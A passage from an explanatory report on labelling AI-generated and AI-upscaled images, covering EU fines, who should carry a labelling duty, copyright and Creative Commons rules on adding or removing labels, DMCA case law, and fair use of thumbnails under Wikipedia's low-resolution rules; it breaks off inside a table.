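Participants in the German and transatlantic experiments saw labels on whole posts, which they had been asked to judge. Someone scanning a grid of thumbnails pays less attention to each picture, so the direct benefit is probably smaller there. If only some labels are readable, a viewer might also mistake an AI image with an unreadable label for an unlabelled one. The fifth premise seems true, but the benefit is too small to justify carelessly labelling real photographs.

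### Fines and enforcement so far

In the EU, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A holiday company with a turnover of 10 million euros could pay at most 300,000 euros for its unlabelled festival picture, while a group with a turnover of 2 billion could pay up to 60 million. EU institutions can be fined up to 750,000 euros.

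These are maximums, and under the guidelines authorities should consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional. Following the Code of Practice can count in a company's favour. Companies that haven't signed it can expect more requests for information.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Complaints should help with conspicuous cases, such as a tourism campaign showing a festival that residents know never took place, but they will help less with pictures that nobody suspects.

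The EU's labelling duty has applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge its enforcement by fines. The platform audits give some idea of how common labels are, but they don't measure breaches of the AI Act, because Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label their users' deep fakes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues note that China's rules penalise both removing labels and wrongly labelling human-made content as AI-generated. A platform that flags too many pictures therefore also risks a penalty, so the rules' "suspected" category is a sensible choice when a classifier result is doubtful. In India, the main sanction for platforms is indirect. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, which could cost a large social network more than a fixed fine.

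### Model makers, uploaders, hosts and volunteers

A mandate could apply to the company that makes the model, the person who uploads the picture or the site that displays it. Each knows or controls something the others don't.

| Who has the duty | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Knows that AI made the picture, and regulators can find the large companies | Doesn't control thumbnails, and users can avoid marked systems |
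| Uploader | Often knows how the picture was made and what it is meant to show | Regulators would have to find and check millions of people, some of them dishonest |
| Host | Makes the thumbnail and can draw a label of readable size | Depends on a declaration, a mark or a classifier to know which pictures need one |
| Volunteer site | Can ask for a source and delete a doubtful file | Has little reviewing time and no control over copies elsewhere |

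The most enforceable duty would require hosts to show a readable label on every thumbnail they make of a picture, but only if the uploader has declared that AI was used or the file contains a recognised mark. A regulator could test this by uploading 100 marked pictures and counting the labels in the site's search results and galleries. It wouldn't need to identify the pictures' makers or prove that an unmarked picture came from AI. The ruling on AB 2655 makes it uncertain whether a US state could impose such a duty.

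A duty of this kind wouldn't catch undeclared, unmarked pictures. Adding a general duty to detect them would bring back the false accusations and give sites an incentive to label anything doubtful.

Volunteer sites such as Wikimedia Commons can combine declarations with deletion. Suppose a smaller site receives 1,000 uploads a week, 50 of them AI-made, and uploaders declare 30 of those. The 90%-accurate classifier from the worked example then finds 18 of the remaining 20 but wrongly flags 19 of the 950 real pictures. More than half its flags are wrong because uploaders have already declared most of the AI images, leaving few among the pictures it has to check.

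Even so, 37 flags a week is manageable. Volunteers can ask each uploader for the original file, the camera's metadata or a link to the source. They can often replace an AI-upscaled photograph with the original, which Commons prefers. The encyclopedia can also set its own standard of proof and decline a picture just because nobody can show where it came from, whereas a regulator needs good evidence to fine somebody.

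That standard would also exclude some genuine pictures. An old family photograph may have no metadata, no published source and no living photographer, and an anonymous uploader may never answer a volunteer's question. Keeping such a file with a note that its origin is unconfirmed would often be better than deleting it, as long as the thumbnail isn't labeled "AI-generated".

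## Copyright in adding and removing labels

A website usually doesn't own the pictures it labels, so copyright limits what it may do to them. Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a lighthouse with her name in the lower corner. She uses a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. A stranger enlarges the picture with an AI upscaler and uploads the result to a photo-sharing site, which prints "AI-upscaled" next to her name. A blogger then copies the picture and crops off the bottom, which removes both the name and the label.

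The photographer might object to what the site added, to what the blogger removed, or to both.

### Adding a label to somebody else's picture

The site has to make a new copy of the file to print words into the picture. Copying is one of the photographer's exclusive rights, so the site needs permission or a legal exception. Sites commonly get permission from uploaders through their terms of use, but the stranger who uploaded the lighthouse picture can't grant rights that belong to the photographer, so the site has to rely on her Creative Commons licence.

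The labelled copy might also be an adaptation, a changed version of the work, which needs permission too. US copyright law treats an annotated version as a "derivative work" if the changes as a whole amount to original authorship, and adding a standard phrase in a corner hardly meets that test.

German law may be stricter. *Urteil vom 31.10.2014* (OLG Köln, 2014) concerned a public radio station that had cropped a photograph of a demonstration for its website. The Cologne appeal court treated the crop as a modification that needed the photographer's consent, at least because it changed the picture's message. The original showed trees, a police vehicle and many more people, while the crop focused on one protester with a speech-bubble placard and could have come from an indoor event. By that test, a small label in the corner of the lighthouse picture would probably not need consent, but a large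 one across the lighthouse might.

Many countries also give authors moral rights, which they can keep after selling the copyright. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can claim authorship of their work and object to changes or other derogatory treatment that would harm their honour or reputation.

A small, accurate label seems unlikely to harm anyone's reputation, but labeling a news photographer's real picture "AI-generated" could make the photographer look like a faker. The main moral-rights risk in the earlier example would therefore come from the 19,000 real pictures that the classifier wrongly flagged. US law offers these photographers little help because it grants moral rights only for a narrow group of visual works. A photograph qualifies only if the photographer made it for exhibition and it exists as a single signed print or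 a signed, numbered edition of 200 or fewer.

A label drawn by the site avoids most of the problems with copying and adaptation because it leaves the image file unchanged. But the Berne Convention's wording covers more than changes to the work itself, so a false label could still give the photographer grounds to complain.

### What Creative Commons licences require

The Creative Commons attribution licence (CC BY 4.0) lets people copy and adapt a work if they credit the creator, refer to the licence and indicate whether they changed anything. They can do this in any way that is reasonable for the medium, such as in a caption or on a linked page. So the stranger who upscaled the lighthouse has to disclose the change even if no AI law applies. "AI-upscaled" would be a good label, but "modified" would also comply, because the licence has no special rule for AI.

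Version 4.0 also requires each later user to keep any indication of earlier changes. So if the blogger crops "AI-upscaled" out of the picture, they have to repeat the information somewhere, perhaps in the caption. This is a stricter duty to preserve the disclosure than the EU's AI Act places on people who pass images on.

The Cologne photographer had used version 2.0 of a licence that forbids commercial use. It requires the credit for an adapted work to identify how the new version uses the original. The radio station had put the photographer's name below the picture, but OLG Köln held that the station should have written "excerpt from a photograph by" or something equivalent. By the same reasoning, a credit for the lighthouse could read "AI-upscaled version of a photograph by", followed by her name.

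A no-derivatives licence (CC BY-ND) lets people share a work but not an adaptation of it. Version 4.0 permits technical changes needed for another medium or format, and treats other changes as adaptations if copyright law would require permission for them. Sharing a copy with a tiny "AI" in the corner is therefore probably acceptable in the United States, but this is less certain in Germany. A cautious host would leave the file unchanged and display the label over it.

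The upscaling itself is a bigger problem under this no-derivatives licence. Conventional enlargement adds no new expression, but a generative model may redraw the lighthouse's windows or the rocks below it. If the result is an adaptation, the licence doesn't allow the stranger to publish it, even with an honest label.

### Whether "AI-generated" is copyright information

The blogger has removed the photographer's name as well as the label. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), protects "copyright management information". *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text on govinfo, defines this to include the title and other information identifying the work, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms for using it, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of these.

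A photographer's name is plainly on the list, wherever it appears in the picture, but the words "AI-generated" fit the list poorly. They are arguably "other information identifying the work", but they describe how a model made the picture and would apply equally to billions of other pictures. They name no author or owner and set no terms of use. They might qualify as part of a title, such as "AI-generated view of a Roman harbour", but then the section would protect them only because they are in the title.

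A signed provenance record can contain both protected and unprotected information. If the lighthouse photographer's camera recorded her name and a link to her licence, those entries fit the list of protected information, but a statement that a model enlarged the picture probably doesn't. The signature doesn't establish whether the information is protected, because the signer may be a camera maker or an AI company that neither created nor owns the photograph.

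IP Update (2026) reports that in August the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to rule that web addresses can never count as copyright management information. The ruling could help protect a link in an image file to a record that the creator stores online, if that record names the author.

| Information removed from a picture | Is it probably copyright management information? |
|---|---|
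| Photographer's name | Yes |
| "AI-generated" or "AI-upscaled" | No |
| IPTC code for AI-generated media | No |
| Signed record naming the author or licence | Yes, for those entries |
| Signed record containing only the editing history | Doubtful |

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, could add AI labels to the list by regulation. But that wouldn't protect most of them, because Section 1202 applies only when the person removing a label knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement.

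Someone could crop the label off the holiday company's AI-generated festival picture and pass the picture off as a real photograph. This might deceive thousands of people, but it would not conceal copyright infringement if nobody owns copyright in the picture.

The EU counterpart is Article 7 of the 2001 Copyright Directive, which has a similar knowledge requirement. It protects electronic information provided by a rightholder that identifies a work, its author or another rightholder, or the terms of use. A badge added by a photo-sharing site would therefore not be protected, even if it named the photographer.

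### Thumbnails without their notices

Courts have applied section 1202 to thumbnails almost since it became law. The photographer Leslie Kelly sued the operator of an image search engine that had indexed about 35 of his pictures. His copyright notices were in the text of his web pages, so the search engine copied the pictures without them.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp.* (1999), the US District Court for the Central District of California accepted the thumbnails as fair use and separately rejected the claim that the operator had intentionally removed the notices. It read section 1202's ban on intentional removal as covering only removal from the photographer's own product or original work. In any case, Kelly had no evidence that the operator removed the notices on purpose rather than as a side effect of automatic indexing.

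The court applied the rule on distributing copies that have lost their copyright information, which required Kelly to show that the operator knew or should have known that distributing them would lead to infringement. He couldn't show this, because anyone who clicked a thumbnail saw the name of the original website and could follow a link to it, and the search engine warned users that restrictions might apply. Kelly also hadn't shown that any user infringed his copyright, or was more likely to because of the search engine.

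The exception was *Shasta Rainbow*, which the search engine had found on somebody else's site with the notice in fine print along the picture's edge. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held in a footnote that Kelly's section 1202 claims didn't apply to this picture, presumably because the notice had stayed in the pixels. The court didn't address whether anybody could read the fine print in the thumbnail, so the ruling doesn't support the idea that copyright information has to be legible at thumbnail size. An AI label has a weaker claim to protection than Kelly's notices did.

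### What a host has to know

Recent appeals have made the knowledge requirement harder for photographers to satisfy. Elliot McGucken found 337 of his photographs on the picture agency Shutterstock, where contributors had uploaded them without his permission. Shutterstock's software removes all metadata from each upload. Once a reviewer approves the picture, the software makes several thumbnails and adds Shutterstock's watermark.

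In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.*, McGucken objected both to the metadata that Shutterstock had removed and to the name it had added. The Second Circuit rejected both claims on 10 February 2026. For the removal claim, he needed evidence that Shutterstock knew it lacked permission to remove the metadata and knew, or had reason to know, that distributing the pictures would assist or conceal infringement. The court calls this a "double-scienter requirement" ("scienter" is the legal term for guilty knowledge).

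Shutterstock said it removes metadata mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information, and McGucken had no evidence to the contrary. His complaint about the watermark relied on a separate ban on false copyright information, which applies only if the accused actually knows the information is false and intends to assist or conceal infringement. He had no evidence of either. The court did not decide whether a host's watermark on a user's picture could ever be false copyright information.

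Because that question is open, "AI-upscaled" is a safer label than "Created by" followed by the name of an AI company. If a photographer took the picture, the "Created by" label would identify the wrong author, whereas "AI-upscaled" names nobody.

The Second Circuit contrasted Shutterstock with BuzzFeed, the defendant in an earlier case. BuzzFeed had altered the credit on one photograph, knowing that this would conceal that it had no authority to use the picture. A company whose software automatically strips every name from millions of pictures may therefore be safer under section 1202 than an editor who deliberately crops out one name, even though photographers lose their credit either way. The Eleventh Circuit also rejected a claim for lack of evidence about the defendant's knowledge, according to IP Update's *DMCA Scienter Requirement Not Satisfied without Evidence of Knowledge of Inducement*.

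When a claim succeeds, the damages can be much larger than the value of the pictures. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of the actual loss. Shutterstock licensed 165 of McGucken's photographs for a total of $2,131.60, less than the minimum award for a single violation. Non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions owe no damages if they prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that they were breaking the law. A court would have to decide whether Wikimedia Commons counts as one of these.

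### When an upscaler leaves the name out

If a generative upscaler garbles the lighthouse photographer's name, it is unclear whether anyone has removed copyright information.

*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its copyright information too. Two federal appeals courts have since read the section more narrowly. On 21 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit considered floor plans and drawings that graphics companies had made from an architecture firm's designs without including the firm's details. According to Stanford Fair Use's *Flores v. AMH Creekside* (2026), the court held that leaving the information off newly created images is neither removal nor alteration.

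In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (16 September 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to AI output. Programmers complained that Copilot, an AI tool that writes computer code, could reproduce their code without the attribution their licences require. The court held that the tool creates a new work that never contained this information, rather than removing the information from a copy of an existing work. The programmers lost on this point even though they had given examples of "essentially verbatim" output.

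A company that offers AI upscaling could argue that its output is also a new image. The photographer could reply that the stranger put her picture into the software and got a larger copy back, whereas a Copilot user types a request and never handles the original code. Her argument seems stronger if the upscale is faithful than if it redraws most of the scene. She could also sue for ordinary copyright infringement, as the architecture firm is still doing, if the upscale went beyond her licence.

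### The name that a German broadcaster cropped off

A licence can forbid a removal that section 1202 allows. In the Cologne case, the crop removed the photographer's name from the lower right corner, but the radio station had printed it under the picture, with links to the photograph and the licence. Most readers would have considered this adequate credit.

OLG Köln disagreed because a clause in version 2.0 of the licence requires users to "keep intact all copyright notices" and give the author credit. The court read the "and" as creating two separate duties, and the caption fulfilled only the duty to give credit.

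The judges also had a practical reason that applies to thumbnails. Somebody who found the picture through a search engine, without opening the station's article, would see the photographer's name only if it was inside the picture. The same argument supports putting AI labels in the pixels, although the judges didn't consider whether a name in the corner would be readable, or even present, in the search engine's thumbnail.

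Because of the breach, the station had no valid licence from the day it published the crop. The court banned it from publishing the cropped photograph without consent and awarded the photographer 482.13 euros for lawyers' costs before the case, but nothing for the use of the picture.

Version 4.0 is less strict: it requires users to keep a copyright notice supplied with the work, but they can do so in any reasonable manner, so moving the notice to a caption should often be enough. It also restores a lost licence automatically if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

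Neither version treats "AI-generated" as a copyright notice. The Cologne ruling would protect an AI label only incidentally, for example if the label were on the same line as the photographer's name and nobody could crop it out without also removing the name. Version 4.0 gives "AI-upscaled" some protection of its own, because it requires users to keep an indication of earlier changes.

### Why Commons removes visible marks

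Wikimedia Commons wants pictures that people can reuse without words printed on them. Its *Watermarks* page (August 2026 copy) bans marks that significantly obstruct a picture or promote something such as a website. It discourages but doesn't ban other visible watermarks. It accepts invisible watermarks, which users shouldn't intentionally remove.

Wikimedia Commons' *Enforcing license terms* tells uploaders not to print their names in the corner of an image and warns that other users will remove visible watermarks because they reduce image quality. Wikimedia Commons' *Ownership of pages and files* recommends putting such information in the metadata instead, but warns that others may change that too.

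Volunteers disagree about whether the licences allow removal. A contributor who enjoys removing watermarks wrote in The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, that most photographs on Commons are either in the public domain or under CC BY, and that both permit it. This is right for public-domain images, which have no copyright licence to break, but too simple for CC BY, because version 2.0 contains the same clause about copyright notices that decided the Cologne case.

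Lawyers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Commons, are more cautious. In a legal note, they say it is unclear whether section 1202 protects only the information in a watermark or also the way it appears. Under the first reading, a volunteer could move a photographer's name from the picture to the file page, but under the second, doing so could be unlawful. The licences allow attribution in any reasonable manner but also contain terms that could restrict removing notices. The lawyers advise editors to think seriously about the legal issues and consider consulting an attorney before removing a watermark. The Commons page cites the Cologne ruling in support of this caution.

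An AI label is more like the date that some cameras print on a photograph than a watermark as Commons defines it, because it doesn't assert authorship or copyright. Commons doesn't call those dates watermarks, but it discourages them because they spoil the picture and repeat information that is often in the metadata. Users can ask for them to be removed. The same objections apply to an "AI-generated" label in the corner of an image.

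A law that required hosts to keep labels inside images would therefore conflict with how Commons works. If it required the compact "AI" panel recommended earlier for thumbnails, a volunteer who cleaned up the festival picture in the usual way would break the law, and so might Commons if it hosted the clean copy. Somebody would also have to find the AI-generated images among millions of older files and replace each with a labelled version. Teachers and publishers who wanted a clean illustration would have to look elsewhere.

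Tags on the file page avoid this conflict. Wikimedia Commons' *AI-generated media*, in a copy from October 2025, requires categories that identify an image's subject or the software that made it, with a special category for images of living people. It encourages uploaders to record the prompt and recommends crediting both the software and the person who wrote the prompt, as in "Midjourney AI; prompted by Jane Doe". If a volunteer removes a banned watermark, its information has to go on the file page, and the same practice would work for a removed AI label.

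The file page can hold much more detail than a label in the corner of the image, and volunteers can correct it without editing the image. The badge suggested earlier, which uses structured data, could label thumbnails on Wikimedia's own sites while leaving the image itself unmarked for reuse.

### Who owns a generated image

US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule to a picture for which the applicant had named an AI system as the sole author. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Under that approach, somebody who types "Roman harbour at dawn" into an image model supplies an idea, while the model determines the ships, the light and the composition.

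Copyright can still protect human work added to AI output. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures made in Midjourney, the author has copyright in the story and the arrangement of the images, but not in the individual pictures. Similarly, someone who repaints half of the Roman harbour could own the copyright in the parts they painted.

Rules differ outside the United States, according to Wikimedia Commons. British law protects computer-generated works without a human author for 50 years, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. In *Li v Liu* (2023), a Chinese court protected an image made with the model Stable Diffusion because the user had shaped it through detailed prompts, settings and repeated adjustments. The same picture can therefore be free to copy in the United States but protected in Britain. Commons recommends that uploaders add a free licence to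 the public-domain tag to cover countries that protect such images.

A picture without copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. If the model reproduces a protected cartoon character, for example, the character's owner can object.

### What an upscaled photograph keeps

The lighthouse photographer chose the viewpoint, the moment and the framing. These remain visible after upscaling, so her copyright still covers them in the enlarged version. The stranger who upscaled the photo probably gains no US copyright in the added detail, because the software determined how it looked.

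The closest American decision concerns *SURYAST*, a photograph of a sunset that Ankit Sahni had run through an AI program to give it the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In December 2023 the Copyright Office's review board refused to register the result because the program, not Sahni, had determined how to combine the photograph and the style. The refusal didn't affect any copyright in Sahni's original photograph. An upscaler usually changes a picture far less, so a new copyright is even harder to claim.

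If the original photograph is out of copyright, automatic upscaling shouldn't bring it back into copyright in the United States. A restorer who repaints damaged areas by hand might own the copyright in those additions, but not in the original photograph.

In point 128 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that adding a label or icon to a deep fake does not in itself affect whether the deep fake qualifies for copyright. It also reminds deployers that they must still respect copyright in any protected material they use. An "AI" icon therefore doesn't give the holiday company permission to copy a photographer's picture of the harbour into its festival scene.

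The result is similar under US law, where copyright depends on who created what. An "AI-generated" label is at most a clue about a picture's copyright, and the clue is wrong if a classifier mislabelled a real photograph or an artist substantially reworked the output. An "AI-upscaled" label is a useful warning that there may be a photographer to ask for permission. Someone who sees only "AI" on the lighthouse thumbnail might assume the picture is free to use and copy it without credit, which would infringe the photographer's copyright.

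## Thumbnails, fair use and low-resolution rules

Search engines and encyclopedias often show copyrighted photographs without asking the photographer. In the United States they usually rely on fair use, a copyright exception that tends to favour small copies. But a label printed in the picture is harder to read in a small copy, so it needs either a larger copy or more of the space in a small one.

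Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user copied;
- the effect on the work's market or value.

Courts weigh the factors together, and the Act doesn't name a number of pixels that is always safe.

### Leslie Kelly's photographs in a search engine

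Leslie Kelly, the photographer whose claim about missing copyright notices failed, also sued the search engine Arriba for copying his pictures. The Ninth Circuit's decision on appeal, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), is still the starting point for US law on thumbnails. Arriba's program downloaded full-size copies of the photographs, made thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size copies.

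In considering the purpose of the use, the court accepted that Arriba was a business, but it wasn't selling Kelly's pictures or using them to advertise itself. Kelly's photographs of the American West were also meant to give people an aesthetic experience, while the thumbnails helped people find things on the internet. The court therefore called the use "transformative", the legal term for a use with a further purpose or different character, even though Arriba had added nothing to the pictures. By contrast, converting a music CD to MP3 files changes the format but not the purpose, since both versions are for entertainment.

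The nature of the work favoured Kelly because his photographs were creative, but only slightly because they had already been published. The amount copied favoured neither side, because Arriba had copied each picture whole but users might not have recognised a picture from only part of it.

The Ninth Circuit found that the market factor favoured Arriba, partly because the thumbnails led people to Kelly's site. The thumbnails also couldn't replace his photographs, because they became blurry when enlarged. The court reasoned that nobody could successfully sell full-size pictures enlarged from thumbnails. It also relied on the blurriness under the purpose factor.

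The ruling covers only the thumbnails. Arriba had also displayed Kelly's full-size pictures inside its own pages, but neither side had asked for a judgment on those, so the appeal court sent that question back to the lower court.

### Google and the market for small pictures

Perfect 10, a subscription website with photographs of nude models, had a stronger argument about the market because it had licensed another company to sell reduced-size copies for mobile phones. Other websites republished its photographs without permission, and Google's image search made thumbnails of those copies. A district court ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails.

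The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007). Under what lawyers call the server test, Google was displaying copies of the thumbnails because it stored them on its own computers, so it needed a defence. It wasn't displaying copies of the full-size pictures, which came straight from other people's computers through links.

The court held that Google's thumbnails were "highly transformative" because a search engine turns a picture into a pointer to information. Google earned money from advertising on some sites with stolen Perfect 10 pictures. Its advertising programme for partner sites brought in $630 million, or 46% of its revenue, but nobody had worked out how much of that came from those infringing sites.

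The district court had also thought that people might save free thumbnails to their phones instead of paying for downloads. The Ninth Circuit noted that the lower court hadn't found a single such download, so the harm was hypothetical and the market factor favoured neither side. It concluded that Google's fair-use defence was likely to succeed. A photographer who can prove lost sales of small pictures would have a better case than Perfect 10 did.

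### What *Warhol v. Goldsmith* changed

In 1984 the magazine *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist, Andy Warhol, use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. Warhol made 15 further works from it. After Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on a magazine cover, but Goldsmith received no payment or credit.

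In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the purpose factor in fair use favoured Goldsmith, the photographer. Her photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him, and the foundation's use was commercial. The majority found Warhol's new style and message relevant but not enough, because otherwise somebody could make "modest alterations" to a photograph, sell it for the same kind of story and call the result transformative.

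Search thumbnails probably remain fair use after this decision. They still serve a different purpose from the original photographs, and the majority approvingly quoted an earlier ruling in favour of Google's book search. But a website can no longer rely solely on new "expression, meaning, or message", which was part of how *Perfect 10* defined a transformative work.

The Supreme Court also judged each use separately. It considered only the 2016 magazine licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could make or sell the original works. The same 250-pixel file could therefore be fair use in search results but not on a commercial blog that uses it to illustrate the photographer's subject. The small size would still help the blog on the market factor, but would do little to give the blog's use a different purpose.

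### Consent in Europe

EU copyright law has no general fair-use defence, only a list of specific exceptions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a practical result similar to fair use for search engines by asking what the copyright owner had agreed to.

The court's first *Vorschaubilder* ("preview images") ruling, in 2010, concerned an artist who had sued Google over thumbnails of her work. The court held that showing them needed permission and that no exception applied. But it found that she had in effect consented to ordinary image search by putting the pictures on the open web without using available technical means to block search engines. A second ruling, in 2011, extended this reasoning to a photographer who had let others publish his picture online. His consent covered thumbnails even if the search engine had found the picture on an unauthorised site.

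The third ruling, in 2017, resembled the Perfect 10 case. Customers had copied photographs from the password-protected area of a website, and other sites had posted them. The German court applied EU law and refused to presume that a search engine knows which pictures are unlawful copies.

Consent to ordinary image search presumably doesn't extend to AI upscaling. An artist who leaves a page open to search engines can expect a small preview, but has little reason to expect a search engine to publish a large version with invented brushstrokes.

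The EU's Court of Justice considered thumbnails in *VG Bild-Kunst v Stiftung Preußischer Kulturbesitz* (2021). The German Digital Library, an online catalogue of cultural collections, wanted a licence to show thumbnails of artworks. VG Bild-Kunst, which collects fees for artists, would grant one only if the library used technical measures against framing, where another website displays the picture within its own page. The court held that a website needs permission to frame a picture if doing so gets around such measures. Without them, framing a picture that is freely available online with the owner's consent generally needs no new permission.

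The court added that making the picture smaller doesn't change this analysis, as long as the original elements of the work remain perceptible. US law differs on both points. A copy's small size can help a fair-use defence, and under the server test, a site that frames a picture stored on someone else's server isn't displaying a copy.

Measures against framing would also help to keep a picture together with its site-drawn AI label, although that wasn't their purpose in this case.

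### Wikipedia's stricter rule

English Wikipedia allows some non-free images, which are copyrighted pictures hosted under fair use without a free licence. The Signpost's *Reviewing non-free images* (2008) notes that they often appear in Wikipedia's best articles. But Wikipedia aims to offer content that anyone can reuse, so its standard for non-free images is deliberately stricter than US law, according to its image use policy (May 2024 copy).

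Anyone who uploads a non-free picture to Wikipedia has to write a rationale explaining why and how the article needs it. Among other conditions, there must be no free picture that could do the same job, and editors should use as few non-free items as possible and no more of each than necessary. The file must also have the lowest resolution that serves its stated purpose, so that people don't use Wikipedia's copy in place of the original. Free pictures should be uploaded at high resolution.

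Wikipedia's non-free content guideline suggests that about 100,000 pixels is enough for most purposes, but this is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. Wikibooks, a sister project for textbooks, generally allows up to 800 by 600 pixels, almost five times as many. Neither figure comes from *Kelly*. The thumbnails in that case were much smaller than most Wikipedia images, according to Wikipedia's inactive page *Non-free content/Definition of "low resolution"*.

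Editors can tag a file that is too large. The tag, as copied in Koha Wiki's *Template:Non-free reduce/testcases*, contains a request for a smaller version and a warning that non-free media shouldn't be usable as substitutes for the original work. A bot then shrinks the file, and administrators normally delete the larger version after about a week. Editors can exempt a picture if its rationale justifies more detail.

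Wikipedia's rule also limits where thumbnails can appear. A non-free picture may be used only in articles for which somebody has written a specific rationale, and generally not in galleries. According to a complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's mobile apps, lists of related articles and mobile search had shown such pictures outside those articles. A search thumbnail like the ones in *Kelly* could therefore be lawful in the United States and still break Wikipedia's rule.

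Wikimedia Commons accepts no fair-use files, whatever their size. A 2024 copy of its *Village pump/Proposals* page lists "Only free content is allowed" as a principle that people should not propose changing. Labeling a non-free photograph "AI-upscaled" wouldn't make it acceptable there.

### A photograph enlarged fourfold

Suppose English Wikipedia has an article about a theatre that burned down in 1975. No free photograph exists, so the article uses a press photograph measuring 387 by 258 pixels, or 99,846 pixels in total, which is just within the guideline. The photographer still sells prints and licences from a scan 6,000 pixels wide.

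An editor decides that the picture looks poor on a large screen and runs it through an AI upscaler. The new file is four times as wide and four times as tall, at 1,548 by 1,032, or about 1.6 million pixels, which is sixteen times the guideline. The upscaler has also given the carved figures above the entrance, which were grey smudges in the small copy, clear faces that the photographer never recorded.

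The purpose of the use hasn't changed. Wikipedia is non-profit and educational, which favours fair use, but it uses the picture to show readers the theatre, much as a magazine that bought a licence would. Warhol cropped, flattened, traced and coloured Goldsmith's photograph to make *Orange Prince*, and that didn't give the magazine cover a sufficiently different purpose. The fair use argument is even weaker for the upscaled theatre picture, since the software is meant to make the same photograph look better.

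The nature of the work is the same at either size. The photograph is creative and published, so this factor slightly favours the photographer.

It is less clear whether the editor has taken more of the photograph. The upscaler worked only from the 387 by 258 pixel copy, not the scan, so the large file contains no more of the photographer's recorded detail than the small one. That suggests the amount copied is unchanged. But courts ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, and the small copy was already large enough for a 250-pixel picture in an article. The large file also shows her composition at a more useful size. The argument that the editor has taken more seems stronger, but the courts in *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* did not have to consider pixels generated by a model.

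Upscaling changes the market factor most. Printers commonly aim for 300 pixels per inch, at which the small copy would be about 3.3 centimetres wide on paper and the upscaled copy about 13. A local magazine could print the upscaled copy across most of a page. If the magazine didn't mind that the carved faces are wrong, the photographer would lose a sale. An architect restoring the entrance would still need the photographer's scan.

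The small copy therefore has a reasonable fair-use defence, much stronger than the upscaled copy's. A court could still find the upscaled copy to be fair use because of Wikipedia's educational purpose, but using it would be an unnecessary risk.

Wikipedia's own rule is clearer. The upscaled file is far larger than the article needs, and the non-free content guideline calls for close review when a side exceeds 1,000 pixels. Under the style guide, editors should also prefer the original to an AI upscale. If the bot shrank the file back to 387 by 258 pixels, most of the invented detail would disappear, leaving a slightly altered version of the original. Editors should instead restore the old file, which needs no AI label.

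### Whether a label makes the copy fairer

The editor might offer to keep the large file and put an "AI-upscaled" label on the image. Readers would then know that some of the detail is unreliable, and a link to the photographer's website could lead them to the accurate picture. The label might also make the file less attractive to anyone who wants to print it, as a picture agency's watermark does.

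However, honesty about making a copy is not one of the four fair use factors. In *Perfect 10*, the plaintiff complained that Google's frames made people think they were looking at a Google page. The Ninth Circuit answered that the Copyright Act, unlike trademark law, doesn't protect a copyright owner against consumer confusion. AI labels mainly prevent confusion, a problem that copyright law leaves to other rules.

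A label matters to fair use only if it changes the purpose of the copy or its effect on the market. Suppose ten magazines want the theatre photograph, and each would pay $100 for a licence. If the label persuades three of them to buy the accurate version and the other seven print the upscale, the label reduces the photographer's loss from $1,000 to $700.

The editor has a better fair use argument if the article criticises AI upscaling. Such an article might need to show the theatre before and after. The picture would then serve as evidence of what the software did, which wasn't the photographer's purpose, and the label would be part of the explanation. Under *Warhol*, the editor would still need a reason for copying this particular photograph. The editor could say the article needs a real picture to compare with the altered one, but a judge might ask why a free photograph wouldn't do.

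No court seems to have decided whether an AI label affects any of the fair use factors. Under the reasoning in these cases, a label might help a fair use defense slightly, but it wouldn't protect a copy that replaces the original.

### Shrinking a labelled picture

Suppose the article about AI upscaling keeps the enlarged theatre image, with "AI-upscaled" printed on it in capitals 20 pixels tall, which are easy to read when the image is 1,548 pixels wide. The bot follows the low-resolution rule and reduces the file to 387 by 258 pixels, which shrinks the capitals to 5 pixels. In the 250-pixel copy that readers see, the capitals are about 3 pixels tall and illegible, so readers lose the disclosure even though the bot applied the rule correctly.

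A larger label covers more of the picture. Capitals must be about 8 pixels tall to be readable, and at that size "AI-upscaled" needs a panel of roughly 63 by 14 pixels. The panel covers about 2% of a 250-by-167 copy and 9% of a 120-by-80 one, and it is too wide for a thumbnail 60 pixels wide. A host could keep a larger file instead, but that weakens its argument that it copied no more than it needed.

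There are three ways to restore the disclosure.

| Label | Readable in the 250-pixel copy? | Effect on the fair-use argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Yes, as ordinary page text | Almost none, because the file stays small and unchanged | Missing from search results and saved copies |
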